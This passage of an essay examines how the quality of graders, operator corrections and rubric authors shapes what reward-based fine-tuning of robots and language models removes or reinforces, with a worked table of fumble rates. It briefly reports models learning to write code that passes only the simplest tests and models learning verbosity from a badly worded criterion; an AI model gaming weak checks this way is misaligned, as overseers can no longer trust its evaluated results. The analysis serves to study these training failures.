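The same reasoning applies to training with checkable answers. A program that checks the final number in a math problem gives the same reward for a patient explanation and a curt one, so the tone should stay roughly as fine-tuning left it, unless one tone goes along with more correct answers. But the model gets no reward when a false step leads to a wrong number. This kind of training should therefore be good at removing careless arithmetic learned from a hurried writer's examples, but poor at removing the writer's way of addressing the reader. Incomplete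 checks leave more room for bad habits. For example, Wen and colleagues' models learned to write code that passed only the simplest tests.

### The people who judge the results

All these robot methods rely on some human judgment. At Physical Intelligence, people decide whether an attempt succeeded, score the quality of recordings, mark mistakes and take over when the robot goes wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, an operator also chose when the robot switched from its original behavior to the one it was practicing. CUPID needs someone to say which of the 25 test runs succeeded.

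How much of a habit training removes depends on how well the graders work. With the robot that fumbles in 30 percent of its grasps, a penalty of 1 and β = 0.5, if a hurried grader overlooks some of the fumbles, the average penalty shrinks and training removes less of the habit.

| Fumbles the grader notices | Average penalty | Fumbles after training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 5.5% |
| Half | 0.5 | 13.6% |
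| One in ten | 0.1 | 26.0% |
| None | 0 | 30.0% |

If graders mistake the habit for a sign of care and give it a reward of 1 instead, its frequency rises from 30 to 76 percent. A careless grader can change how training treats all the examples in a large collection, rather than just adding some bad ones as a careless demonstrator does.

The graders may also share the demonstrators' working conditions. Amin and colleagues thank their robot operators for data collection and evaluations, so some of the same people may have steered the robot and graded its performance. An operator who has folded hundreds of shirts with the collar down may not consider that way of folding a fault.

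Operators' corrections receive even less scrutiny. Amin and colleagues automatically label every correction as positive, whatever its estimated advantage. They consider this reasonable if experts always correct the robot well, but acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality when they have to interrupt a running robot. If operators look after several robots at once and take over in a hurry, the policy will learn their hurried movements as good ones. Checking corrections the same way as the robot's own actions would reduce this risk.

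For language models, people write the rules and criteria that an AI rater uses to grade answers. A badly worded criterion from someone like Katya could affect every answer graded with it. If the criterion rewards "thorough" answers because its author had no time to say what a good answer must contain, the model being trained may learn to be long-winded, even if all the demonstrators were brief.

Conditions for these workers therefore matter more per person than conditions for demonstrators. They are also cheaper to improve, because there is much less of this work. Watching 600 attempts at folding a shirt, of up to 200 seconds each, takes at most about 33 hours. A company could have three people judge every attempt independently, with time to replay the difficult ones, for about 100 hours of wages. Slowing down everyone who contributed to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations would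 cost far more.

Three graders with enough time would still miss a fault that their instructions don't mention. They could report such faults if the company paid them for the extra time and let them add to the criteria.
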